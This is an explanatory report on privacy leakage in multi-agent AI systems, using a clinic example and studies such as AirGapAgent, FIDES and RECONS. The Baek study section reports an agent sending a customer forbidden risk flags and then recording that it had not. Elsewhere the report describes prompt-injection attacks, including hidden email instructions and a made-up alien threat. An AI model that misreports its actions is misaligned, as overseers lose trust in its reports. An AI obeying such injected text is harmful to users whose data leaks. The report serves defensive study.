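Privilege separation adds a channel, and Provos and colleagues warn that an intruder who controls the child could use it to send malformed requests that exploit errors in the monitor. However, the channel carries only a few kinds of request, and the monitor has only 900 lines of code, so auditors can examine it closely. The errors that matter most are now in a much smaller amount of code.

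Provos and colleagues considered a design with three processes that would have isolated the encryption code after login. They concluded that it would improve security only slightly, because a logged-in user can usually run any command under that account. It would also have required more copying of data between processes. The split into two processes helped because it separated the code that strangers can reach from the code that controls the computer.

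A clinic could divide its software in the same way. An agent that reads emails from strangers is easy to attack, so giving it access to the patient database is risky. If it can only ask a separate program whether a particular appointment time is free, an attacker who takes over the agent can find out which times are free but can't read patient records. If it can ask another agent for anything in free text, the protection depends on that second agent judging each request correctly.

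### Rules about which services may connect

Operators can limit lateral movement by restricting which services may connect. In the ten-part model, suppose an intruder can always move along an open connection, but access rules allow connections only within five separate pairs. The expected loss falls from 18.3% to 4.0%. The chance of losing everything falls from 18.3% to about one in ten million, because the intruder would have to break into every pair separately.

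These figures assume that the rules are correct and that the software enforces them. Minna and Massacci found many techniques for enforcing access rules, and tools that generate rules from observed traffic. But they knew of no tool or technique that tests whether the rules are correct, can withstand an attack or would contain an intruder who controls a service. A rule based on observed traffic may also permit an unnecessary connection because a service used it.

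Even correct access rules do not control what passes through a permitted connection. *SafeNom* (2026), a paper on rules that also take account of the data, gives the example of an application that must encrypt personal data before storing it. Existing tools can require the application to call the encryption service before it writes to the database, but the application can do so and still store the unencrypted data. Similarly, a rule that lets the clinic's coordinator write to its reminder worker does not stop the coordinator from including a diagnosis.

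*SafeNom* describes correct data handling as a property of the whole application, because each service can do its own job properly while a later one uses the wrong value. Correct handling is harder to enforce when different teams run the services, as they often do. A clinic would have the same difficulty if its insurance worker belonged to an outside company, because it could see what it sends to that worker but not what happens afterwards.

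### How one chat service opened hundreds of data stores

A breach in August 2025 shows how much an intruder can reach through a single connected service. Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses use with their customers. Many businesses had connected Drift to their customer databases at Salesforce. Drift accessed these databases with OAuth tokens, which are digital keys that let one service act inside another without a password.

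The intruder proceeded in stages:

1. From March to June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and downloaded material from it, according to findings by the security firm Mandiant that The Record reported.
2. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and stole the tokens for its customers' connections.
3. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe.
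4. The intruder searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake.

According to CyberScoop, Salesloft published its findings in September but did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account or Drift's cloud systems. The first two stages are therefore less clear than the later ones.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that it affected them, according to a later report by The Hacker News. The actual number of victims is uncertain because the first figure may include organisations that lost nothing and the second omits any that did not disclose the theft.

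Larsen and colleagues at Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform that explained the thefts. The customers' databases were separate, but each accepted Drift's token, so breaking into Drift was enough to reach them all. In the ten-part model, this is like giving one part the credentials for the other nine. Even if none of the nine can reach any other part, the chance of losing everything rises from almost zero to 2%, the same as for the monolith, and the expected loss rises from 2% to 3.8%.

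The fourth stage also shows that stolen data can lead to further break-ins. Larsen and colleagues believe that the intruder mainly wanted passwords and keys. A password in a support request is stored as text in a customer database, but it may open a system that Drift had no connection to. An agent that copies a password into a message or a log creates the same risk.

This breach supports only limited conclusions about agent systems. Although Drift is an AI agent, the published accounts describe stolen tokens and do not suggest that anyone manipulated its language model. The connections also linked separate companies rather than parts of one application. A single case cannot show how often such breaches happen, or whether the victims would have been safer with fewer, larger systems.

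Some boundaries did limit the damage. Salesloft's investigation found only limited reconnaissance in its main application, which ran separately from Drift, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. The intruder also used stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues report that the tokens could open only accounts whose owners had specifically connected them to Drift, not others in the same organisation.

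## Agent designs that limit what is passed on

Splitting a task can protect data if it keeps the data away from the agents most likely to reveal it. Several research groups have built agent systems this way and measured large reductions in leakage. These reductions apply to the observers the researchers had in mind, usually whoever reads the final answer or talks to the system from outside, but at least one agent inside the system often still sees all the data.

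### Separate agents for finding, checking and writing

A single agent may have too much to do at once if it has to read a document, identify what is private and write a summary that leaves it out. *1-2-3 Check*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, therefore divides the work among three agents. An extractor lists the events in a meeting transcript, a checker classifies each event as private or public, and a third agent writes the summary.

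In the main test, people at a meeting discuss some public matters and a secret about a colleague before that colleague joins. The summary should include the public matters and leave out the secret. The table compares three agents with a single agent, and with a single agent instructed to work through the same steps as the three. Both models date from 2024. The three-agent rows show the arrangement with the fewest errors overall for each model.

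| Model and setup | Leaks the secret | Omits public information | Makes either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o, one agent, step by step | 2.0% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, three agents | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one agent | 29.5% | 23.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one agent, step by step | 3.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three agents | 3.0% | 19.5% | 20.5% |

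The three agents leaked much less than the ordinary single agent. Li and colleagues report an 18-point improvement for GPT-4o, but that figure comes from a different arrangement, which leaked in 5.0% of cases and omitted public information in 20.0%.

The single agent that worked step by step is the better comparison. It leaked no more than the three agents did, but it left out too much. So working in steps seems to account for most of the privacy gain, while dividing the steps among agents made the summaries more complete. That advantage may be partly luck, because the researchers used the same test to pick the best of eight multi-agent arrangements.

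The leak rates measure only what appears in the final summary. The extractor always reads the whole transcript, and the checker sees every event the extractor lists. In the arrangement that worked best for Llama, the writer could read the transcript too, so three agents saw the secret instead of one.

Li and colleagues also tracked private content from stage to stage. With GPT-4o, it was present in 83% of cases when the checker marked private items and passed them on, and in 25.5% when the checker was supposed to remove them. The 83% is high by design, but the 25.5% means that the checker often failed to remove private items. Llama's figure was higher with removal (83.5%) than with marking (31.0%), which is hard to reconcile with the design. With either model, someone who read the agents' messages would find private content far more often than someone who read the summaries.

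El Yagoubi and colleagues measured both places when they tested defences on scenarios without an attacker:

| Defence | Final outputs that leak | Internal channels that leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Separate roles for the agents | 22% | 28% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Filter on the final output | 1% | 31% |

Separating the roles more than halved the leaks in the output but barely changed what the agents told one another.

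### The limits of the agents' own judgement

1-2-3 Check relies on a language model for every privacy decision, and models do not reliably follow instructions to keep information private. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that negotiate with one another while holding private information. Even with explicit instructions not to disclose it, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%.

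Failure to recognise private information does not seem to be the main cause of leaks. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite research in which models identified sensitive content correctly 98% of the time but leaked it in about a third of interactions. That research produced PrivacyChecker, a module that agents can use to check whether a disclosure is appropriate. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports substantially higher risks when fixed test questions were turned into live interactions between agents, so a model that answers questions about privacy well may still leak private information when it acts as an agent.

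The voting defences against combining answers also depend on the agents' judgement, and they fail to block some harmful combinations. More reliable designs either withhold the data from the agent or use an ordinary program to restrict what the agent can send.

### Withholding data from the agent that meets strangers

An assistant that books a restaurant table has to talk to the restaurant, which may ask for more information than it needs. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides this job between two language models. The first, a minimiser, reads the user's task and personal record and selects the fields that the task requires. The second receives only those fields and talks to the outside party. The outside party's messages never reach the minimiser, so they cannot manipulate it into releasing more. If the conversation shows that another field is needed, the user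 has to approve its release.

The division resembles the privilege separation in OpenSSH, because the part that strangers can manipulate has little to give away. To test it, the researchers invented 20 people with 26 fields each and had an outsider ask for one field at a time. In the attack, the outsider changes the apparent situation, for instance by claiming that aliens will attack Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. The table shows how often the agents protected fields that the task did not need:

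| Model | One agent, no attack | One agent, attack | Two models, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |

These models are from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may not be misled by a story about aliens. The design's protection doesn't depend on whether they are, because a model cannot reveal a field it never received. However, the minimiser sometimes withheld too much. With Gemini Ultra and no attack, the share of proper questions the system answered correctly fell from 98.9% to 88.7%.

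Those results come from the easier questions, asked in multiple-choice form. When Gemini Ultra gave free-form answers across the full set of fields and tasks, the two-model design protected 84.2% of the private fields under attack, compared with 31.3% for the single agent.

The minimiser also needs a precise task. When it was given only the general domain, such as "recommendation", protection in the absence of an attack fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. It stayed at 100% for a doctor's appointment but fell from 95.7% to 50.0% for film suggestions. Withheld fields can also be guessed from the ones that remain. For example, an email address often contains its owner's name.

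This design exposes less information to the restaurant, but not to an administrator who can read both models' prompts, because the minimiser still reads the full record and the second model's prompt contains another copy of part of it.

### Labels that a program enforces

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design in which each piece of data carries a label. The label lists who may read the data and records whether the data come from a trusted source. An ordinary program checks the labels.

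When an agent combines data, only readers allowed to see every piece may see the result. Suppose the clinic labels a diagnosis as readable by the doctor and the insurer, and a phone number as readable by the doctor and the reminder company. Only the doctor may receive a message containing both. If an agent tries to send that message to the reminder company, the program blocks it, whatever the agent's reasons.

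FIDES also separates the model that plans from the text that might mislead it. To summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it works as follows:

1. The planner requests the emails. The program stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks an isolated model, which cannot use any tools, to summarise the contents. The program stores the summary in a second variable.
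3. The planner asks the program to send the second variable to the colleague. The program checks the labels and sends it only if the rules allow.

An email with hidden instructions could spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient, because the planner never reads it.

The planner sometimes needs information about a variable's contents. It can then query the isolated model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which carries at most one bit. The program can permit such answers where it would block free text. But twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one patient among a million, and the labels record an answer's type but not how many answers came before it, so a designer would have to count them separately.

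Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack. Without them, attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, so dividing the work between two models was not enough by itself. FIDES with rules completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Its extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3% when the rules were off.

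The guarantee covers data an agent sends, but not what its choices reveal. For example, an urgent oncology booking would still hint at the diagnosis. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every action with visible effects once the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. They also leave out clues from timing and message length. They assume that no adversary can see what the models read and write, so the guarantee does not cover an intruder with access to the prompt logs.

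Reader labels also do not enforce data minimisation. If the insurer may read the whole record, the program will let an agent send all twelve fields for a claim that needs five. When combining two facts with the same permitted readers reveals a third, the label on the pair is still no stricter than the label on each. AgentDojo does not test for either problem because it measures resistance to attacks, not ordinary over-sharing.

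### Filtering the messages between agents

A more direct approach is to inspect each message and remove what should not be there. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that masks every sensitive field outside the channel's allowed set before an agent sends a message or writes to shared memory. They tried it on 120 scenarios:

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channels leak | 31.5% | 2.4% |
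| Final output leaks | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Task succeeds | 78.6% | 73.9% |

Internal leaks fell sharply, and a clinic may accept a loss of 4.7 points in task success. With so few scenarios, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 8.2 points. Most of the extra failures came from tasks in which one agent legitimately needed another's data.

In a stricter test of 50 scenarios, the researchers let agents share no sensitive data at all, and task success fell to between 35% and 65%. Ogundoyin and Ikram describe this as a fall of 30 to 65 points, but the figures in the original paper are the success rates that remained. If these tasks would otherwise have succeeded as often as those in the filter trial, the loss was about 14 to 44 points.

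The filter also relied on lists, supplied with each scenario, of the sensitive fields and the fields the task needed. A real filter might not have such lists. A clinic could write them for its database, but it would be much harder to list everything a patient might mention in an email.

### Deciding by recipient

The same policy number is proper in a message to the insurance worker and a leak in a message to the reminder worker. A filter that removes it from both protects the patient but stops the insurance check. RECONS, a filter designed by Ogundoyin and Ikram, takes the recipient into account. It handles each message in three steps:

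1. **Detect.** Pattern matching finds values such as account numbers, a second tool recognises other names and terms, and a language model looks for sensitive facts expressed in ordinary prose.
2. **Decide.** A program checks whether this recipient may have this value. If the channel does not name a recipient, as with logs and tool calls, it uses a general list of permitted fields.
3. **Transform.** If the recipient may not have the value, RECONS disguises it. An account number becomes another number in the same format, which someone with the key can reverse, and a name becomes a consistent false name. RECONS rewrites sensitive prose, or deletes it if rewriting fails.

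The researchers developed RECONS on 80 scenarios and tested it on another 405, each in six arrangements of agents. The protected values appeared 34,884 times, and the rules permitted 303 of those appearances. The table compares RECONS with Presidio, an open-source tool that removes fixed types of personal data, and with blanket redaction, which removes every value the detector finds.

| Method | Forbidden disclosures that remain | Permitted disclosures that survive |
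|---|---|---|
| No filter | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with one list for all recipients | 29.81% | 100% |

These are shares of individual appearances, so they are not comparable to the earlier shares of runs that leaked. The 0% for no filter is puzzling, since a system that removes nothing should preserve every permitted disclosure.

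RECONS removed nearly as much as blanket redaction while preserving far more of what the agents were allowed to share. The evidence for that advantage is limited, however, because all 303 permitted appearances came from 10 scenarios. The last row weakens the case for deciding by recipient even more, because using the same list of permitted fields for everyone worked almost as well. Checking the recipient stopped roughly 190 more forbidden disclosures out of 34,581, but also blocked about 18 permitted ones.

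The recipient check may have had few chances to make a difference, since most of the scenarios contained nothing that any agent was allowed to pass on. In the clinic, however, the insurance and reminder workers need different fields. A single list for both would either expose the diagnosis to the reminder worker or hide it from the insurance worker.

Of the 10,116 disclosures that got past RECONS, 95.5% were values that its detector missed, so the choice of rule made no difference to them. Another 4.5% involved channels without a named recipient, and only seven occurred after RECONS had transformed the value. If RECONS had detected every value and the other failures had stayed the same, about 1.3% of the forbidden disclosures would have remained instead of 29.25%.

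The detector did worst on facts whose sensitivity depends on their meaning. RECONS left 55.7% of diagnoses, legal strategies and similar values exposed, compared with 23.3% of identifiers and other fixed-format values. Among channels, exposure was highest in the arguments that agents send to tools, where 43.9% remained.

### When splitting lowers exposure

Splitting lowers exposure most clearly when no agent holds everything. Gupta and colleagues found that agents used fewer surplus facts when each held only one person's data. AirGapAgent doesn't meet this condition because its minimiser reads the full record, but a small change would bring it closer. The minimiser first uses the field names to decide which fields the task needs, then copies out their values. A database query could do the copying instead, so no language model would see a value that the task didn't require. This works for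 a phone number or a date of birth, but not for clinical notes, because someone has to read a note to know which parts matter.

Something other than the agent's own judgement also has to enforce the division. A scheduling worker that can read the diagnosis may still include it in a message, even if instructed to ignore it. If its database account returns only the name, preferred times and appointment time, the worker has no diagnosis to pass on. A limit at the database is also more dependable than a filter on messages, because the database stores the diagnosis in its own field, while a filter has to recognise it in a sentence. Agents may still get around the limit, for example if another worker saves the diagnosis to a shared memory that the scheduling worker can read.

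Even a strict division gives little protection against an observer who can combine the parts. The clinic could give each worker a different code for the same patient, but some workers would still share the patient's name or the appointment time, and matching appointment times can link a name to a phone number. If eight doctors all start appointments on the hour, the match only narrows the phone number down to eight possibilities. The jobs require these shared fields, so the clinic has to limit how many people or programs can read more than one worker's data.

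It is uncertain how often fragments can be joined in practice. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for cases in which two agents' data together revealed a protected value that neither agent had. A language model flagged 503 of 172,949 pairs, but the researchers checked these by hand and rejected them all. Patil and colleagues, by contrast, built their scenarios so that joining the answers would reveal something. Direct over-sharing is therefore probably the more common problem in ordinary tasks. But a search through pairs can miss a secret divided among three agents, like John's undiagnosed heart worry.

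## How to reckon the risk of the whole system

To choose between one agent and several, a designer needs to know who could read the data, which neither a count of copies nor a leak rate shows. One way to find out is to work through the system one observer at a time:

1. List the observers, meaning everyone who could read any channel, including staff, suppliers and intruders. If two of them could pool what they see, add the pair as a further observer.
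2. List the channels that each observer can read.
3. Join what those channels carry, counting each field once however many copies there are.
4. Add what the observer could infer from the joined fields and from its likely outside knowledge.
5. Estimate how likely the observer is to misuse the result, and how much harm that would do.

The risk of the whole system is the sum of p × h(V) over all observers, where V is everything an observer could learn, p is the chance that it misuses V in a given year, and h(V) is the harm that misuse would cause. The designer has to judge the harm of V as a whole, because a name and a diagnosis may each be harmless alone but damaging together.

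The designer then scores a single-agent version by the same rules, including its tool calls, logs and memory, which AgentLeak left out.

### Four observers of the clinic

The table compares three of the clinic's designs: one agent that loads the whole record, a coordinator that passes the whole record to three workers, and workers that fetch only their own fields. In all three, an agent sends five fields to an outside company's insurance tool and texts the patient a reminder, and a log keeps every transfer in full. The table shows how many of a patient's twelve fields each observer gets if the tool call and the reminder contain only what they should. Where an agent holds more than it should send, the table also shows the most the observer could get.

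| Observer | One agent | Coordinator passes the full record | Workers fetch their own fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, reading the reminder | 1, at most 12 | 1, at most 12 | 1, at most 2 |
| Log administrator | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Insurance tool's vendor | 5, at most 12 | 5, at most 12 | 5 |
| Intruder in one worker (or in the only agent) | 12 | 12 | 2, 3 or 5 |

Patients may know everything in their own records, so the risk is that the reminder mentions the diagnosis and someone else sees it on the phone. This can't happen when workers fetch their own fields, because the reminder worker never has the diagnosis.

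When workers fetch their own fields, the log administrator sees only eight, but these include both the name and the diagnosis, so the harm may be almost as great. The administrator can also infer information beyond those eight fields. If the diagnosis is type 1 diabetes, the administrator can guess that the patient takes insulin, although no agent accessed the medication field. The vendor can make the same guess from its five fields.

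The risk from an intruder depends on how many patients are exposed, as well as how many fields. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients and handles 50 appointments a day, and an intruder controls one agent for a day. If that agent fetches its own data, it needs a database account, which the intruder can use to look up other patients among the 10,000. A worker that receives everything from a coordinator needs no account, so the intruder sees only what the coordinator sends for that day's appointments, which involve at most 50 patients.

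| Agent the intruder controls | Fields per patient | Patients within reach | Values exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only agent | 12 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| A worker that receives full records | 12 | 50 | 600 |
| The insurance worker, fetching its own fields | 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| The same worker, limited to the patient in hand | 5 | 50 | 250 |

The wasteful coordinator is safer against this intruder than workers that fetch their own fields, unless the database limits each lookup to the patient whose appointment the worker is handling. Compromising the coordinator is still as dangerous as compromising the single agent. A similar problem arises if the vendor runs the insurance worker for the clinic. Without that limit on lookups, the vendor could read five fields about every patient, whereas a single agent inside the clinic would send the vendor data only about patients whose cover needs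 checking.

The best design also depends on which fact would do the harm. Suppose each agent has an independent 2% chance of a break-in during a year, and the intruder stays long enough to see a particular patient's data. The chance that the intruder learns each fact is:

| Fact | One agent | Coordinator passes the full record | Workers fetch their own fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2.0% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
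| Name | 2.0% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| Clinical notes | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0% |

Workers that fetch their own fields protect the clinical notes completely, but the diagnosis is no safer than with one agent, and the name is less safe because two workers hold it. At a fertility clinic, where being a patient is itself private, the added risk to the name could be a good reason to keep a single agent.

The same method measures how much exposure each additional agent adds. If the clinic adds a worker that fetches the medication list to check for dangerous combinations, the log administrator sees nine fields instead of eight, while the vendor and the patient see nothing new. If it adds a worker that only rewords the reminder, the administrator learns nothing more, but three workers instead of two hold the appointment time. This raises an intruder's chance of learning the time from 4.0% to 5.9%, too large an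 increase to justify better wording.

### Checking the whole run

In the first table, a reminder should contain one field but could contain twelve. Only recorded runs can show where a real system falls in that range. In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of this kind, which Baek, Noh and colleagues describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

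Each institute contributed six routine office tasks with no attacker involved, such as sending welcome emails to new employees or handling a refund. The tasks tested five kinds of failure: not recognising sensitive data, sending data to the wrong audience, breaking an explicit policy, collecting or passing on more than the task needed, and opening records outside the task. Each institute built its own test program and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for 720 runs across both institutes. A fourth model played the user and then judged the full record of each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions about correctness and safety.

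The table gives the share of runs that met every correctness and safety criterion:

| Tasks and test program | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, Singapore's program | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Singapore's tasks, South Korea's program | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's tasks, Singapore's program | 21.4% | 36.4% | 19.2% |
| South Korea's tasks, South Korea's program | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

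The agents met most individual criteria, including 80% to 100% of those on safety, but usually failed at least one during a run. Model B's results on Singapore's tasks also varied greatly between the two programs, although the institutes had tried to align them. A leak rate measured in one test environment may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

Agents can complete a task correctly without doing so safely. In one task from Singapore's program, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. Models A and C completed this task correctly every time, but none of their runs was fully safe.

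One run of the refund task shows why Baek and colleagues want testers to judge the full record, not just the last message. The agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags on the account. It then sent the customer the flags and recorded that it had not revealed them.

The full record also shows when a run never tested the risk. In another task, an agent was supposed to summarise software issues without repeating any secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judging model rated this safe, but a human reviewer said the criterion did not apply. For a given model, set of tasks and program, up to 19.1% of the safety criteria did not apply because the agent never reached the relevant step. A designer who counted such runs as safe would underestimate the risk. Overall, the judging model agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of the criteria the reviewers checked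 in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's.

The institutes tested only single agents, so their results do not show whether a team would do better. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, documents, tools and memory under one privacy policy. For now, a clinic would have to run its own comparison, for example by running invented patient cases through each design and reading every channel.

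### Budgets that last beyond one run

A single run can look safe even when an observer could combine many runs into a full description of a file. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, limit this with a disclosure budget for each file or other object that an agent handles. Their system lets a cloud model plan work on private files without reading them. A trusted local program gives the model a description of each file in a fixed form, which covers its kind, role, sensitivity and how recent it is, but includes no names or text. The local program then carries out the model's plan on the real files.

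Each field disclosed about a file counts toward that file's limit. The file's kind adds 0.5, its role 2, each tag describing its contents 1, and each link to another file 3. Repeating a field adds nothing. The local program withholds any field that would take the file over its limit. This works like the privacy filter described earlier, but it counts descriptive fields instead of ε.

The costs exist because each new field shrinks the group of files that fit the description. Yu and colleagues gave a simulated adversary 15 candidate files and measured how often it picked the right one:

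| Fields disclosed | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6% |
| Kind | 33.5% |
| Kind and role | 78.6% |
| All the fields tested | 94.1% |

With 30 candidates, all the fields together still identified the right file more than 88% of the time.

Yu and colleagues give a proof that the budget limits this shrinkage. If N files fit at the start and the limit is τ, at least N × e^(−τ) should still fit when the budget runs out. With 1,000 files and a limit of 3, that would leave about 50. The proof requires each field to use at least ln b of the budget, where b is the number of values the field can take. Their argument is that a field with b values splits the group into at most b parts, so the part containing the target has at least 1/b of the files.

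That step is wrong because the parts can be unequal. If a group has 99 code files and one configuration file, learning that the target is the configuration file leaves a group of one, although the bound implies 50.

A weaker guarantee does hold. If every file is equally likely to be the target, an observer with no outside knowledge has an average chance of at most e^τ/N of identifying it. In the example, the observer has a 1 in 99 chance of identifying each code file and always identifies the configuration file, so the average is exactly 2 in 100. A low average means that typical cases are protected, but unusual ones can still be exposed, as in the census reconstruction.

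By default, the system also counts too little against the budget for the proof to hold. A file's kind can take six values, so it should count for at least ln 6 ≈ 1.79 instead of 0.5. At 0.5, even the average guarantee would limit correct matches among 15 files to 11%, but the adversary reached 33.5%. At 1.79, the limit is 40%, which is consistent with the result. Yu and colleagues present the budget as a practical rule, not a full information-theoretic guarantee.

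To protect a patient with a rare illness, a clinic could check before each disclosure how many records would still fit, and refuse if there would be too few. Yu and colleagues mention such monitoring as a stronger option. However, a refusal would depend on the data, so it could itself reveal to the observer that the patient is unusual.

To see what happens when budgets run out, the researchers ran 58 tasks in a row without resetting the budgets. Average use rose to 100% of the budget, from 61% when tasks were run separately, and the local program withheld eight objects from the planner entirely. Overall plan quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but for coding tasks it fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because those tasks repeatedly used the same files. No raw secret, such as a password, reached the planner. The tests used synthetic tasks and cloud models available in early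 2026, including Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers did not repeat the matching test with budgets in place, so their results show that the budget stops further disclosure, but not that it does so early enough to keep a file anonymous.

A budget that reset with each session would have the same weakness as Apple's daily allowance. The system gives each file a new random label in every session, but a planner that recognises an unusual description could combine that file's fields from two sessions. A team's shared budget would therefore have to cover every session as well as every agent.

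### What observers already know

No designer can list everything an observer might know. A neighbour may have seen the patient enter the clinic, and an insurer may hold years of claims. Any estimate of what an observer could infer is therefore incomplete.

A designer can still test how much the answer depends on outside knowledge. Suppose k patients fit a description, and the observer's outside knowledge makes any one of them at most η times as likely as another. Yu and colleagues show that the chance of picking the right patient is then at most

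η / (η + k − 1).

With ten patients who fit, the limit is 10% if the observer knows nothing else (η = 1), 36% if η is 5, and 85% if η is 50. A design that is acceptable only when η is close to 1 is fragile.

Some designs can be compared without estimating what an observer already knows. If the observer sees everything in the second design that it sees in the first, the first can't reveal more. The eight fields that the log administrator sees when workers fetch their own are all among the twelve that the single agent loads, so using workers is at least as safe against the administrator. This assumes that the log adds nothing else, such as which worker made each request. When each design shows the observer something that the other hides, the comparison depends on what the observer already knows.

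### Who bears the risk

A single total can hide how badly each person is harmed. Suppose one design exposes the appointment times of 100 patients, with a harm of 1 each, and another exposes one patient's HIV status to a violent partner, with a harm of 100. Both designs score 100, but few people would call them equally acceptable. The harm weights are also guesses, and a designer who wants a particular answer can probably find weights that produce it.

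The table of observers is therefore more useful than the total. Before adding anything up, a clinic can use it to reject any design that could show the vendor clinical notes. The clinic can also report the greatest risk to any one patient beside the total. Yu and colleagues similarly measure a system's disclosure by its most exposed object instead of by the sum. A maximum has the opposite fault from a total, because it doesn't show how many patients are that exposed.

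### The monitor is an observer too

Detecting when harmless fragments together reveal sensitive information requires access to all of them. A monitor that reads every message could do this, but it would also gather in one place the data that the clinic had divided among its workers. An intruder would then have good reason to attack the monitor instead of the workers.

The clinic should add the monitor to its list of observers and score it like any other. How much it exposes depends largely on how long it keeps what it reads. At 50 appointments a day, a full log kept for 90 days covers 4,500 appointments, while one kept for a week covers 350. A monitor that checks each message and then deletes it holds very little at any moment, though an intruder could still copy messages as they pass.

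A monitor can enforce a budget like the one in PlanTwin by keeping a list of which fields the observer has received about each patient, without seeing the values. The list would still show who the clinic's patients are unless a code replaced their names. This approach works for structured requests, but to find a diagnosis in free text, the monitor has to read the text.

The AEPD recommends a selective "no log" policy for components that several activities share, such as a language model. The component records each request's origin and type, but not its content. Each activity keeps its own log of the content, under its own rules. The AEPD also suggests replacing users' identities in logs with codes and setting expiry dates. Separate logs make it harder for one administrator to see everything, but they also make it harder to investigate a leak that spans several activities. That drawback seems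 acceptable if the clinic can combine the logs for an investigation once two people approve.

### What official guidance requires

As of early December 2026, few official documents set rules for data that passes between agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, contains recommendations, not legal duties. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice rules out all the clinic's designs, since each handles a diagnosis.

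The US standards institute, NIST, plans a set of security controls for multi-agent systems, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still lists the set only as a proposal ("super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI). The British regulator's January report is not formal guidance either, according to *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* by the law firm A&O Shearman.

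The AEPD considers that the GDPR requires an organisation that uses agents to design and document its data flows, identify the third parties behind each system and determine their legal roles. If using agents means that more recipients get personal data, the organisation must also tell the people concerned who those recipients are.

In the AEPD's example, a health facility's agent sends data to an insurer under an insurance contract. Both organisations are controllers, each responsible for its own use of the data. A company that supplies the agent to the facility as a service is a processor, which handles the data on the facility's behalf. The clinic would therefore have to record the insurer separately from the company running its insurance worker, even if both receive the same five fields.
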